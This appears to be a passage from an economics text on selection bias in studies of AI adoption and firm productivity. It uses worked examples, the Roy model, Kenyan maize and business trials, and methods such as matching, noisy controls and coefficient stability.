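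Evidence from workers seems to contradict this. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries (the US and six in Europe) in January and February 2026. They asked workers whether their employer rewards individual performance, promotes on performance rather than length of service, and acts on consistently poor performance. Workers one standard deviation higher on an index of these answers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in their jobs. The relationship remained positive after controls for country, demographics and firm characteristics.

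Personnel practices strongly predict AI use among workers but not among British firms. The British survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses AI in its processes at all, whereas the worker survey depends on how many employees use it. Good personnel practices might have little effect on whether a firm adopts AI but a large effect on how many of its employees use it. In the worker survey, the same person also describes both the employer and their own AI use, so someone who is doing well at work may describe promotions more favourably and also be keener on new tools. Research on US factories makes a similar distinction between process and people practices.

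Bick and colleagues also asked whether employers encouraged AI use, provided AI tools or offered training. Among workers who had neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if it didn't. Once the regression included encouragement, tools and training, the management index no longer predicted AI use.

Management still matters for the bias, because encouraging staff and buying them tools are probably how well-managed firms come to use more AI. The omitted-variable formula uses the difference in management between adopters and non-adopters, regardless of how management led to adoption.

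Simpler comparisons also find that better-managed firms are more likely to use AI. Bick and colleagues reproduce ONS figures in which 2% of British firms in the lowest tenth of management scores used AI in 2023, compared with 20% in the highest tenth. Across nine countries, the correlation between average management scores and the share of firms using AI in production is 0.83, though the sample is small and the countries differ in many other ways.

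### Evidence from executives

In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which doesn't score management, larger, more productive and higher-paying firms use AI more, while older firms and those with older directors use it less. The higher productivity of AI users could reflect better management, but it could also be a result of using AI.

In the same survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the past three years. Since 69% of firms use AI, at most about 16% of users (11/69) can have noticed an effect. Unless executives are badly wrong about their own firms, AI is unlikely to explain most of the productivity gap between users and non-users.

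Bick and colleagues doubt that AI adoption is as high as the survey's 69%, partly because its American sample appears to contain too many large firms. About 30% of the sampled firms have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2% of all US firms. This weakens the adoption estimate more than the finding that productive firms use AI more, unless that relationship is very different among small firms.

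In the British data, labour productivity in 2020 averaged £268,800 per worker among AI users and £193,500 among non-users. But among firms with the same management score, size, industry, age and region, more productive firms were no more likely to adopt AI. Productivity is therefore a poor substitute for a management score in predicting which firms adopt AI.

### Cause and association

Good management may lead firms to adopt AI, or something else may lead to both. Bloom and colleagues found that when a large new plant opened in a US county, management scores rose at existing plants there, but only in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry. Managers who change companies could bring AI tools as well as their targets and KPIs. Bick and colleagues leave open whether performance-focused management causes firms to promote AI or both come from an underlying trait of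 the organisation.

AI could also have improved management. Coyle and colleagues reduce this risk by using management scores from three years before they measured adoption, but they can't remove it, because the survey first asked about AI in 2023 and some firms may already have been using it in 2020. Their results for firms that hadn't yet adopted AI are more convincing, because using AI can't have raised those firms' earlier scores. Among these firms, those with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to plan to adopt AI in 2024.

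The bias has the same direction whether better management leads firms to adopt AI or a third factor leads to both, because adopters are better managed than non-adopters in either case. The exception is management that improved because of AI, since that improvement is part of AI's effect on the firm.

### How much bias the evidence implies

Both claims therefore hold reasonably well for an overall management score. The data also allow a rough estimate of the bias, which is much smaller than in the running example.

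That example assumed that 60% of well-managed firms and 20% of the others adopt AI, but in the British matching results the rates are closer to 34% and 28%. If half of all firms are well managed, these rates imply that 55% of adopters and 48% of non-adopters are well managed, a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.417. If good management raises log output per worker by 0.15, as the Indian and American results suggest, the bias is 0.15 × 0.07, or about 0.01, instead of 0.125.

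This rough calculation may well understate the bias. It uses only firms that considered AI applicable, and the ONS figures show adoption rising much more steeply with management score among all firms. The score also misses some of what makes a firm well run. But even a bias two or three times as large would be smaller than the German estimate of about 5.5%, so management as these surveys measure it probably can't account for that whole estimate by itself. If the bias is this small, another omitted trait wouldn't have to be very important to reverse the direction of the total bias.

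### Innovative culture

The most likely candidate is an innovative culture, a willingness to try new products and methods and to tolerate failures. Such a firm would probably try AI early. It could also have lower output today because it pays people to work on things it can't sell yet.

Culture is harder to score than management. The British and American surveys have no separate score for it, so researchers rely on indirect signs, and these disagree:

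- **Research and development.** In the German survey, AI users were far more likely than non-users to do R&D continuously. In Britain, 41% of AI users did R&D in 2021 or planned to, against 46% of non-users, and with controls the R&D firms were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to use AI. The British sample leaves out firms that considered AI irrelevant, and if few of those do R&D, this could account for much of the conflict.
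- **Who decides on new products.** Among British firms with several sites, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. Coyle and colleagues note that local control may be a sign of an innovative culture, but it could also just mean that the sites do different kinds of business.
- **Other spending on the future.** British AI users spent about six times as much on advertising and marketing in 2021 as non-users, and about four times as much on software. These are raw averages, and a few very big spenders could account for much of the difference.

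It is also unclear whether innovative firms produce less in the meantime. In the US plant survey, R&D explains about as much of the productivity spread as management does, and Bloom and Patnaik report that plants with more structured management also do more R&D and patent more. This suggests that the average innovative firm is more productive, probably because it already earns money from earlier research. A loss of current output is more plausible for firms starting a new project and for young firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that young firms use AI more.

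Suppose some firms have a tenth of their staff working on products that won't sell for years, and these staff would otherwise be as productive as their colleagues. Current output per worker at these firms is then 10% lower, or −0.105 in logs. If 40% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters are such firms, omitting this trait adds a bias of −0.105 × 0.20, or −0.021. Combined with the +0.01 bias from management, the total is about −0.01, so the estimate is slightly too low.

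Only spending that would have happened without AI contributes to this bias. Time that staff lose learning to use a new AI tool is part of the effect of AI in that year, and a study of current productivity should include it. The two are hard to tell apart in company accounts because the same team may be testing an AI tool and developing a new product in the same month.

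## Selection on level and selection on gain

The bias formula assumed that AI has the same effect in every firm. If some firms gain more than others, and those firms are also more likely to adopt, the comparison between adopters and non-adopters goes wrong in a second way. Economists often use "selection bias" for both errors:

- **Selection on level:** adopters would have been more (or less) productive than non-adopters even without AI.
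- **Selection on gain:** adopters gain more (or less) from AI than the other firms would.

### Splitting the raw gap

The raw gap, which is the regression estimate with no controls, compares the adopters' average y(1), their log productivity with AI, with the non-adopters' average y(0), their log productivity without it. Adding and subtracting the adopters' average y(0), which nobody can observe, splits the gap in two:

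raw gap = (adopters' y(1) − adopters' y(0)) + (adopters' y(0) − non-adopters' y(0))

The first bracket is the average effect of AI on the firms that adopted it. The second is selection on level.

The effect on adopters isn't the same as the average effect on all firms. If p is the share of firms that adopt, then

average effect = p × effect on adopters + (1 − p) × effect on non-adopters

where the effect on non-adopters is what they would gain if they did adopt. Rearranging this shows that the effect on adopters exceeds the average effect by (1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' effects. The full decomposition is therefore

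raw gap = average effect + level difference + (1 − p) × (effect on adopters − effect on non-adopters)

The last term is selection on gain. It is zero if AI has the same effect everywhere.

In the running example, suppose AI now raises log output per worker by 0.12 in well-managed firms and lowers it by 0.02 in the rest. Half of the 100 firms are well managed, so the average effect is still 0.05. As before, 75% of the 40 adopters and a third of the 60 non-adopters are well managed.

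- Effect on adopters: 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.085
- Effect on non-adopters: 0.33 × 0.12 − 0.67 × 0.02 = 0.027
- Selection on level: 0.30 × 0.417 = 0.125
- Selection on gain: 0.60 × (0.085 − 0.027) = 0.035

The raw gap is 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.035 = 0.21, compared with 0.175 when every firm gained 0.05.

Whether selection on gain counts as a bias depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI paid off for the firms that bought it needs the effect on adopters, 0.085, and only selection on level biases that estimate. A government considering a subsidy for the remaining firms needs the effect on non-adopters, 0.027. A study that removed selection on level perfectly would still estimate 0.085, about three times the effect the government needs.

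### The Roy model

Predicting the signs of the two terms requires a theory of which firms adopt. Economists usually start from the Roy model, named after A. D. Roy, who described in 1951 how people sort themselves into occupations. In its general form, a firm adopts a technology when the gain it expects exceeds the cost.

The gain from AI is roughly a percentage of output, while much of the cost is a fixed sum of money. If g is the proportional gain, Y the firm's output and F the cost, the firm adopts when g × Y > F, or

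g > F / Y

Suppose an AI system costs $50,000 a year regardless of firm size. A firm with annual output of $500,000 needs a 10% gain to break even, while a firm with annual output of $5 million needs only 1%.

If adoption costs are unrelated to gains, adopters will on average gain more than non-adopters would, because a larger gain is more likely to exceed the cost. Selection on gain is then positive. It can be negative when the firms with the most to gain also face the highest costs.

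The model makes no such prediction about selection on level. A firm's productivity without AI is related to adoption only if it is related to the gain or the cost, and that relationship could be positive or negative.

Firms also act on the gain they expect, which may differ from the actual gain. In the running example, ten less well managed firms adopt AI and lose 2% of their output per worker, perhaps because they believed a salesman's claims. Twenty well-managed firms would gain 0.12 but don't adopt, perhaps because their old software would be expensive to replace.

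### When strong firms adopt

Strong firms will be the main adopters if good management makes AI more useful. There is good evidence that this was true of computers. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) studied 720 firms in seven European countries between 1999 and 2006. It scored each firm's "people management" (how it hires, promotes and rewards staff and deals with poor performers) and counted its computers per employee.

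At firms with an average score, having 10% more computers per employee was associated with about 1.4% more sales per employee. The figure was about 2.8% at firms one standard deviation above the average and practically zero at firms one standard deviation below it. The relationship was only slightly weaker, though estimated much less precisely, when the regression included a separate intercept for each firm. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher also had about 13.5% more computers per employee.

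Well-managed firms therefore got more out of computers and bought more of them, which is positive selection on gain. Selection on level looks weaker in these data. Without the interaction with computers, a one-standard-deviation increase in people management was associated with only 0.039 more log sales per employee, an imprecise estimate.

The result may not carry over to AI. Bloom and colleagues found no significant interaction between computers and other kinds of management, such as setting targets and monitoring. But in the British data on AI, targets and performance indicators predicted adoption, while employment practices hardly did. If AI works like the computers of 2000, the practices that raise its returns are not the ones that lead British firms to adopt it, so selection on gain could be small even though management strongly affects those returns.

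Size also favours adoption by strong firms, since large firms tend to be more productive and can spread a fixed cost over more output. *The Innovation Tax* found that return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) fell by 5.17 percentage points at smaller US banks that adopted generative AI and by 1.29 points at larger ones. The paper had predicted a larger fall at large banks, because they have more old systems to connect to the technology. The result would make sense if much of the cost is fixed, though the study measures profits rather than productivity, and counts a bank as an adopter when its filings mention generative AI.

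Fixed costs make selection on level more positive and selection on gain less positive. A large firm adopts even if it expects to gain only 1%, while a small firm that would gain 8% does not.

### When weak firms adopt

Weak firms may have more to gain from AI if it can do the tasks they do badly. There is experimental evidence of this among workers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 software developers got an AI coding assistant. The assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with a wide margin of error. Less experienced developers were more likely to use it and gained more from it.

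AI might replace scarce management in the same way. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared the number of new firms in different areas before and after the release of ChatGPT. Areas it classed as high in AI gained about five more new firms per quarter than they would have otherwise. The whole increase came from small firms, and the number of large entrants fell. The study attributes this to generative AI lowering fixed costs and replacing managers whom a small firm can't afford. The evidence is indirect because a count of new firms doesn't show which of them use AI, but it is at odds with the idea that AI helps only firms that are already well managed.

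Disruption can also deter strong firms from adopting, as it did the well-run warehouse that had too much output to lose. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found a possible case of this in company takeovers. They had found that British establishments owned by US multinationals got more out of IT than others, and wanted to know whether US firms had bought establishments that were already good with it. Before the takeover, the establishments that US firms bought were, if anything, less productive and got less out of their IT than those that other firms bought, although the differences were not statistically significant. The advantage appeared only in the second and third years after the takeover. One explanation is that reorganising a plant costs about the same whether it is well or badly run, so it makes sense to buy a badly run one and improve it. There were only 261 observations from before the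 takeovers, so this is only a hint of negative selection.

If weak firms adopt more, the bias changes direction. Suppose the adoption rates in the running example are reversed, so that 20% of well-managed firms and 60% of the others use AI, and that AI raises log output per worker by 0.05 everywhere. Then 25% of adopters and 67% of non-adopters are well managed. Selection on level is 0.30 × (−0.417) = −0.125, so the estimate is 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075. The researcher would report that AI lowers output per worker by about 7%, although AI raises it by 5% in every firm.

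The table combines both sets of adoption rates with three assumptions about who gains. "Gain most" means an effect of 0.12 for that group and −0.02 for the other, so the average effect is 0.05 in every row.

| Which firms mostly adopt | Which firms gain most | Selection on level | Selection on gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well managed | All gain the same | +0.125 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Well managed | Well managed | +0.125 | +0.035 | 0.210 |
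| Well managed | Less well managed | +0.125 | −0.035 | 0.140 |
| Less well managed | All gain the same | −0.125 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Less well managed | Less well managed | −0.125 | +0.035 | −0.040 |
| Less well managed | Well managed | −0.125 | −0.035 | −0.110 |

Selection on level determines the direction of the bias in all six rows because good management adds 0.30 to output, while the gains from AI differ by only 0.14. For a technology with larger and more uneven effects, selection on gain could determine the direction instead.

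### Hybrid maize in Kenya

In the third row, strong producers adopt but weak ones would gain more. Suri (2009) found roughly this pattern among Kenyan farmers in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2011. Hybrid maize had been available for decades and had raised yields by 40% to 100% in field trials, yet many farmers didn't plant it. Suri used data on about 1,200 households in 1997 and 2004 to test whether those farmers would have gained little from it.

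In a simplified form of the model, a farmer's log yield is

- without hybrid seed: a + θ + τ
- with hybrid seed: a + θ + τ + (b + φθ)

Here τ is general skill, which raises yield equally with either seed, and θ is a trait that also affects the gain from hybrid seed. If φ is negative, farmers who do better with ordinary seed gain less from switching. Suri's estimates of φ were consistently negative, most clearly in the sample that excludes two of the 22 districts, both of which had lost many adults, probably to HIV.

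Farmers who always planted hybrid seed had a good return. Those who switched in and out of it had a return of about zero, so small changes in price or supply could change their minds. A small group never planted it, although their estimated return was the highest, at about 150%.

The farmers who never planted hybrid seed seem to have held back because seed and fertiliser were hard for them to get. In 1997 the nearest fertiliser seller was on average 9.3 km from farmers who didn't use hybrid seed and 4.9 km from those who did. Seed sold for the same price across the country, so sellers couldn't charge more in remote places and had little incentive to go there. In terms of the Roy model, the farmers with the highest gains from adopting hybrid seed also had the highest costs of adopting it.

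Selection on level was therefore positive and selection on gain was negative. Separate calculations for each year support this, since the average effect of hybrid was larger across all farmers than among those who used it.

Standard methods gave very different answers with the same data. OLS estimates of the return ranged from 50% to 100%. Household fixed effects gave 9% or less, probably because this method relies on the farmers who switched, and they gained almost nothing. Using distance to the nearest seller as an instrument gave 150% to 200%. Suri's estimate of the average return was 60%. The OLS estimates were fairly close to it, but possibly only because the two selection terms partly cancelled out.

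The 150% figure needs some caution because it describes farmers who planted hybrid in neither year, so it depends on the model. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, points out that the method requires that general skill, τ, not affect adoption. A farmer who maximises profit would violate this, since a 10% gain is worth more on a bigger harvest and so is more likely to cover the extra cost of hybrid seed. In Suzuki's simulations, the method gave the right answer for farmers who switched, but not for those who always or never adopted. The same objection applies to AI, because a more productive firm also earns more from the same percentage gain.

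A firm in a remote town with slow internet and no local IT consultants is in much the same position as these farmers. It might gain a lot from AI and still be right not to buy it, because installing and maintaining it there could cost more than the firm would gain.

### When productivity drives adoption

Management quality and location change slowly, but firms also have good and bad years, which can affect when they adopt AI. This reverse causality is part of selection on level, not a separate term in the decomposition. If a firm adopts because it is doing well, it would have been more productive than others that year even without AI.

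A firm can use the profit from a good year to buy AI. Suppose a good year raises the firm's log productivity by 0.10, and 70% of this gain remains a year later, in line with the persistence of 0.6 to 0.8 that Syverson reports. The firm is then still 0.07 above its normal level in its first year of using AI. If 40% of adopters had a good year just before adopting, and 20% of non-adopters had one at the same time, the bias is 0.07 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.014.

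A bad year can also prompt adoption, for instance when a retailer loses customers and turns to AI to cut costs. With the same numbers, the bias is −0.014. But a researcher who compares the retailer before and after adoption will overestimate the effect of AI. A firm that is 0.10 below its normal level would be only 0.07 below it a year later even if it did nothing, and the researcher would mistake this recovery of 0.03 for an effect of AI.

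*The Innovation Tax* may contain an example of banks adopting AI when they were doing well. In its main panel regression, banks that used generative AI performed better, and the paper concludes that the leading banks are the ones that adopt. But the regression gives each bank its own intercept, which should remove any lasting advantage. It therefore compares a bank's performance with that bank's own average, so the result fits better with adoption during good periods. When the paper instead compared adopters with a weighted group of non-adopters, return on equity fell by 4.28 percentage points after adoption.

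Suri checked whether good harvests paid for hybrid seed. If money were the only obstacle, farmers who took up hybrid between 1997 and 2004 should have had better harvests than other non-users in 1997, and the same yields as regular users once they had switched. Farmers who gave it up should have shown the reverse. Suri's tests rejected this combination of predictions. Credit was also fairly easy to get, since 41% of households applied for it in 2004 and 83% of those received it. But Suri notes that the households most short of money may not have applied.

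Controlling for last year's results may not solve the problem. Suzuki shows that Suri's method remains biased when farmers know about a shock before they choose their seed, even if the researcher observes the shock and includes it in the regression. This is probably because the shock and the expected gain can both affect the decision to adopt. A firm with plenty of cash may try AI for a small expected gain, whereas a firm that adopts in a bad year probably expects a large one. Among adopters, good years are therefore associated with small gains.

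### Why random assignment removes both terms

In a randomised trial, chance rather than the choice described by the Roy model decides who gets AI. The two groups therefore have the same expected productivity without AI and the same expected gain from it, so the level difference and selection on gain are both zero.

If a researcher gives AI to 40 of the 100 firms in the running example at random, about half of them will be well managed, as will about half of the other 60. With gains of 0.12 and −0.02, the averages are:

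- Firms with AI: 0.5 × 0.42 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.20
- Firms without AI: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.15

The difference is 0.05, the true average effect, and the researcher can find it without knowing anything about management. In a single trial, one group may still have more well-managed firms by chance, but this error, unlike selection bias, shrinks as the number of firms grows.

Most AI trials randomise workers rather than firms. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a growing number of these trials, many in artificial settings. Others randomise inside a single business. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments across millions of users and products on one online retail platform. Such a trial can measure AI's effect on that company very precisely, but the company had already decided to try AI, probably because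 it expected to benefit. The choice of where to run the trial therefore reintroduces selection on gain.

### Trials on whole firms

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Half of the owners got free use of a WhatsApp assistant, built on GPT-4, that answered questions about their business. The other half got a standard business guide. The researchers randomised within groups of owners of the same gender and similar past performance. They measured profits and revenues in four surveys over the next two months, and 97% of the owners completed all four.

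The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it combined gains and losses. Owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the trial gained 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, while those below the median lost 0.09, or about 8%. The estimated gain (p = 0.07) is less certain than the estimated loss. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% among the weaker businesses.

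The weaker owners' questions and the advice they got were no worse than the stronger owners', but the two groups followed different suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell from the messages whether an owner was a high or low performer, and it did no better than guessing. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or buy advertising, which lowers profits if sales don't rise. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

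This is the opposite of the result for software developers, where the least experienced gained most. A coding assistant suggests the next few lines for a task that someone has already chosen, but a business owner has to decide which of two dozen suggestions are worth trying. If AI adoption by firms is more like the business owner's situation, strong firms gain more.

The trial also gives an idea of how large selection on gain might be. The effects of +15% for strong Kenyan businesses and −8% for the others differ by 0.22 in logs. In the British data, 31% of firms used AI, and the share of well-managed firms was about 0.07 higher among adopters. If the effect of AI were also 0.22 larger for well-managed British firms than for others, selection on gain would be 0.69 × 0.07 × 0.22, or about 0.01, which is as large as the bias from selection on level calculated from the same adoption rates. Kenyan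 businesses that are one or two years old are a poor guide to British companies, but there is no reason to assume that selection on gain is the smaller problem.

It is less clear that firms select on gain. The assistant was free, and 88% of the weaker owners, whom it harmed, used it at least once, compared with 84% of the stronger owners, whom it helped. The researchers also found no difference in the effect for people who had used ChatGPT before the trial. Those people had chosen AI for themselves, so they should have benefited more if adopters were good at predicting their own gains.

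In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a later trial with 515 high-growth startups that randomised guidance on using AI rather than access to it. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of the startups got AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random group also got case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

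The startups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was unchanged. The largest revenue gains were at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical startup gained much less than the average gain.

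Both groups had AI, so the factor of 1.9 is the effect of knowing where to use it, not of adopting it. Some of that effect may come from advice that would have helped a startup without AI. Still, this is the best experimental evidence that management know-how and AI work better together, because firms received the know-how at random. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen could only compare firms that were already well or badly managed.

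### What a trial measures

A trial and an adoption study can produce different results even if both are free of bias, because they estimate effects for different groups of firms. An adoption study that removed selection on level would estimate the effect on firms that chose AI, while a trial estimates the average effect on the firms that took part, including many that wouldn't have bought AI themselves. In the running example, the effect is 0.085 for the adoption study and 0.05 for the trial.

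Most trials also measure the effect of an offer. In Kenya, 275 of the 322 owners offered the assistant (85%) used it. If the offer did nothing for the other 15%, the effect on those who used it is the measured effect divided by 0.85. This is a local average treatment effect (LATE).

Firms that choose to take part in a trial can differ from other firms. The Kenyan owners had answered a Facebook advertisement and completed three surveys before the trial began. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The trial's result is free of selection bias for these owners, but it may not apply to a family firm with 200 employees.

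The trials were also short, lasting two months in Kenya and ten weeks for the startups. A price cut can fail in that time, but a manufacturer might still be in the early dip in productivity that can follow adoption. Each trial tested one form of help, whereas the firms in an adoption study use whatever AI they thought suited them.

A trial can't show which firms would adopt on their own, because it assigns the tool at random. Suri made this point about hybrid maize, arguing that an experiment can show returns differ between farmers but not how farmers choose whether to plant it. A trial could address this by asking firms, before assignment, how much they would pay for the tool. If those willing to pay more also gained more, that would be direct evidence of selection on gain.

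## Controlling for management, and judging what remains

Researchers can address omitted management quality by measuring it and adding it to the regression. With a perfect measure, the estimate in the running example equals the true effect, because adopters produce 0.05 more than non-adopters both among well-managed firms and among the rest. Real management scores are noisy, so adding them removes only part of the bias.

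### A management score with errors

Suppose a survey sorts the 100 firms into two management groups and puts 20% of them in the wrong one, at random:

| Survey rating | Uses AI | Number of firms | Share truly well managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 26 | 92% |
| Good | No | 24 | 67% |
| Less good | Yes | 14 | 43% |
| Less good | No | 36 | 11% |

Adopters are still better managed than non-adopters with the same rating, by 26 percentage points in one group and 32 in the other. A regression that controls for the rating averages these gaps to 0.284, which leaves a bias of 0.30 × 0.284 = 0.085. Controlling for the rating therefore lowers the estimate from 0.175 to 0.135, still far above the true effect of 0.05.

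A rating that is right for 80% of firms removes only about a third of the bias. A coin toss would be right for 50%, and the rating's correlation with true management quality is 0.6, so it accounts for only 36% (0.6 squared) of the variation in management. Even if the rating were wrong for only 10% of firms, the estimate would be 0.10, twice the true effect.

The errors also lower management's coefficient in this regression to 0.16, from its true value of 0.30. A researcher might conclude that management has a modest effect and that controlling for it barely changes the AI estimate, when both results come from errors in the management score.

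A noisy management score is more useful for detecting confounding than for removing it. In this example, the survey rates 65% of adopters and 40% of non-adopters as well managed. The difference is smaller than the true one, but any reasonably large sample would reveal it. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt make this point in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left Than on the Right*. Here, "on the left" means using the score as the outcome of a regression on AI adoption instead of as a control.

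This assumes that errors in the management ratings are random, but an executive who has just bought an AI system may describe the firm's monitoring too favourably. In the extreme case, the survey rates every adopter as well managed and every non-adopter correctly. Among firms with a good rating, 75% of adopters and 100% of non-adopters are truly well managed. Controlling for the rating therefore reverses the direction of the bias and gives an estimate of 0.05 − 0.30 × 0.25 = −0.025.

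### Matching on observed traits

Some AI studies match adopters with similar non-adopters instead of using a regression with controls. They may pair firms in the same broad categories of size, age and industry (coarsened exact matching), or firms whose recorded traits give them a similar probability of adopting (propensity score matching). Entropy balancing reweights the non-adopters so that their average traits equal those of the adopters.

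Like a regression with controls, these methods assume that among firms with the same recorded traits, adoption is unrelated to anything else that affects productivity. Matching firms on the noisy survey rating above gives an estimate of 0.133 instead of 0.135. The small difference arises because matching gives more weight to the groups with more adopters. The advantages of matching are that it doesn't require a straight-line relationship between, say, size and productivity, and that it shows when an adopter has no comparable non-adopter.

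Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics*, used a survey of about 9,000 French firms to study how much productivity growth varies from year to year, rather than the level of productivity. They matched AI users with non-users on size, age, productivity, industry and use of other digital technology. Productivity growth was 6% to 10% more volatile among AI users. But they did not match on management quality, and a badly run firm might both buy AI on impulse and have erratic results.

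Fontanelli and colleagues call their causal evidence "not fully definitive". They also went beyond matching by testing a period before firms could have adopted modern AI, and found no such relationship. This makes permanently erratic management a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change at about the same time as AI adoption, such as a new chief executive.

Other studies combine matching or reweighting with a second method. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity: Early Evidence from a Small Open Economy*, used propensity score matching and then compared changes in productivity over time. They found that the average gains from AI were small, delayed and short-lived. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, used an instrument to deal with endogeneity, and entropy balancing only as a check on selection on observed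 traits.

### Inferring productivity from what firms buy

Economists who estimate production functions also have a substitute for a management score, which is to infer a firm's unseen productivity from its purchases. Olley and Pakes (1996) used investment. If two firms have the same capital and one invests more, it probably expects to be more productive, perhaps because it has better managers. As long as investment always rises with productivity, a researcher can calculate productivity from investment and capital and control for it. Levinsohn and Petrin use materials or electricity instead, partly because more than half of their Chilean sample reported no investment. Ackerberg and colleagues showed that both methods can leave no independent variation in labour from which to estimate its coefficient, and changed the procedure to avoid this. All three versions assume that only one unseen trait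 drives the purchases of firms with the same other inputs. This is less plausible when firms adopt AI, because a firm may invest heavily either because it is productive or because it is installing AI. Firms may also adopt AI because of unseen differences in demand or in the cost of changing equipment, which the basic method largely rules out. The method also assumes that next year's productivity depends only on this year's, which leaves out any lasting effect of AI unless the researcher adds adoption to that relationship. And if productivity and capital fully determined adoption, controlling for them would leave no variation in adoption from which to estimate its effect.

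### Management as cause, condition and consequence

Whether a researcher should control for management, and how, depends on its role. It can have three at once:

- **Cause:** better management makes a firm more likely to adopt AI.
- **Condition:** AI has a larger or smaller effect in well-managed firms.
- **Consequence:** AI changes how the firm is managed.

Controlling for management removes bias when management affects both adoption and output, which is the case the omitted-variable formula describes.

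If the effect of AI depends on management quality, controlling for management is not enough. Kazakis (2025), in *Conditional Gains*, found that firms with a larger share of AI-skilled workers were not more efficient on average, but that the relationship depended on other factors. As in the Kenyan trial, an average effect near zero may combine gains for some firms with losses for others.

In one version of the running example, AI raises log output per worker by 0.12 in well-managed firms and lowers it by 0.02 in the rest. A regression with a perfect control for management gives an estimate of 0.064, which lies between the average effect on all firms (0.05) and the average effect on adopters (0.085). OLS gives more weight to groups in which adoption is more evenly split, and 60% of well-managed firms adopt AI, compared with 20% of the rest. To estimate the two effects separately, the researcher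 has to add an interaction between the AI indicator and the management score.

Controlling for management can bias the estimated effect of AI if adoption itself changes how a firm is managed. An AI system might give managers daily figures they never had before, or replace routines they used to follow. In older US factories, structured management practices declined after AI adoption.

### Why the timing of the score matters

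A small causal diagram separates management before adoption from management after it:

- earlier management → AI adoption
- earlier management → output
- AI adoption → output
- AI adoption → later management → output

Controlling for management quality before adoption addresses the bias that arises because management affects both AI adoption and firm performance. But if AI improves performance partly by changing management, controlling for management quality after adoption removes that part of AI's effect from the estimate.

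Suppose a researcher gives AI to half of the firms at random, so there is no selection bias. AI directly raises log output per worker by 0.02. It also raises the share of well-managed firms among its users from 50% to 60%. Good management raises log output per worker by 0.30, so this adds 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The total effect is 0.05, and a simple comparison of the two groups would give an unbiased estimate of it. But comparing only firms that are equally well managed after adoption would give an estimate of 0.02.

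A control measured after adoption can also create bias where there was none. In another hypothetical trial, AI again goes to a random half of the firms and raises log output per worker by 0.05. Half of the firms in each group also hire an able operations director, who raises it by 0.20. The later management score is high if a firm has either AI or the new director, but the score has no effect on output. Among high-scoring firms, half of the AI users have the director, while all of the non-users do, because nothing else could have given them a high score. Comparing these firms gives 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.50 = −0.05, so AI appears to lower log output per worker by 0.05 when it actually raises it by the same amount.

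This score is a collider, a variable that two other variables both affect. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, warn that adding control variables indiscriminately can create or amplify bias. Their method, discussed below, assumes that the controls predate the treatment.

The remedy is to use a management score from before adoption, as Coyle and colleagues did with British firms. The score should preferably come from well before adoption, since a firm may reorganise in preparation for AI. But older scores can be less accurate because firms change. If 20% of firms have moved to the other management group at random since the survey, the old score is as noisy as the one in the table above, and the estimate is again 0.135.

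AI adoption may also affect controls other than management. Fontanelli and colleagues observed firms' other digital technologies only in 2018, but measured volatility from 2014 onwards and allowed for AI adoption as early as 2012. If a firm bought customer-management software because its AI system needed the data, matching on that software could hide part of AI's effect.

### From observed traits to hidden ones

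Even with early and accurate controls, some traits will be missing. An AI coefficient that hardly moves when researchers add the controls they have is weaker evidence than it seems that the missing traits don't matter much, though researchers often make this argument.

Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, gives an example with made-up data on education and wages. In it, education has no effect on wages, but ability affects both. Ability has two unrelated parts, one of which varies far more between people than the other. Without controls, the education coefficient is 0.202. Controlling for the part that varies more lowers it to 0.002, close to the true value of zero. Controlling for the other part lowers it only to 0.200. The coefficient looks very stable in this second case only because the control explains hardly anything about wages.

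A useless control barely raises R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. In Oster's example, the useful control raises it from 0.004 to 0.990, while the useless one raises it only to 0.013. Oster looked at 27 well-cited economics articles that relied on stable coefficients and found that only two mentioned R-squared.

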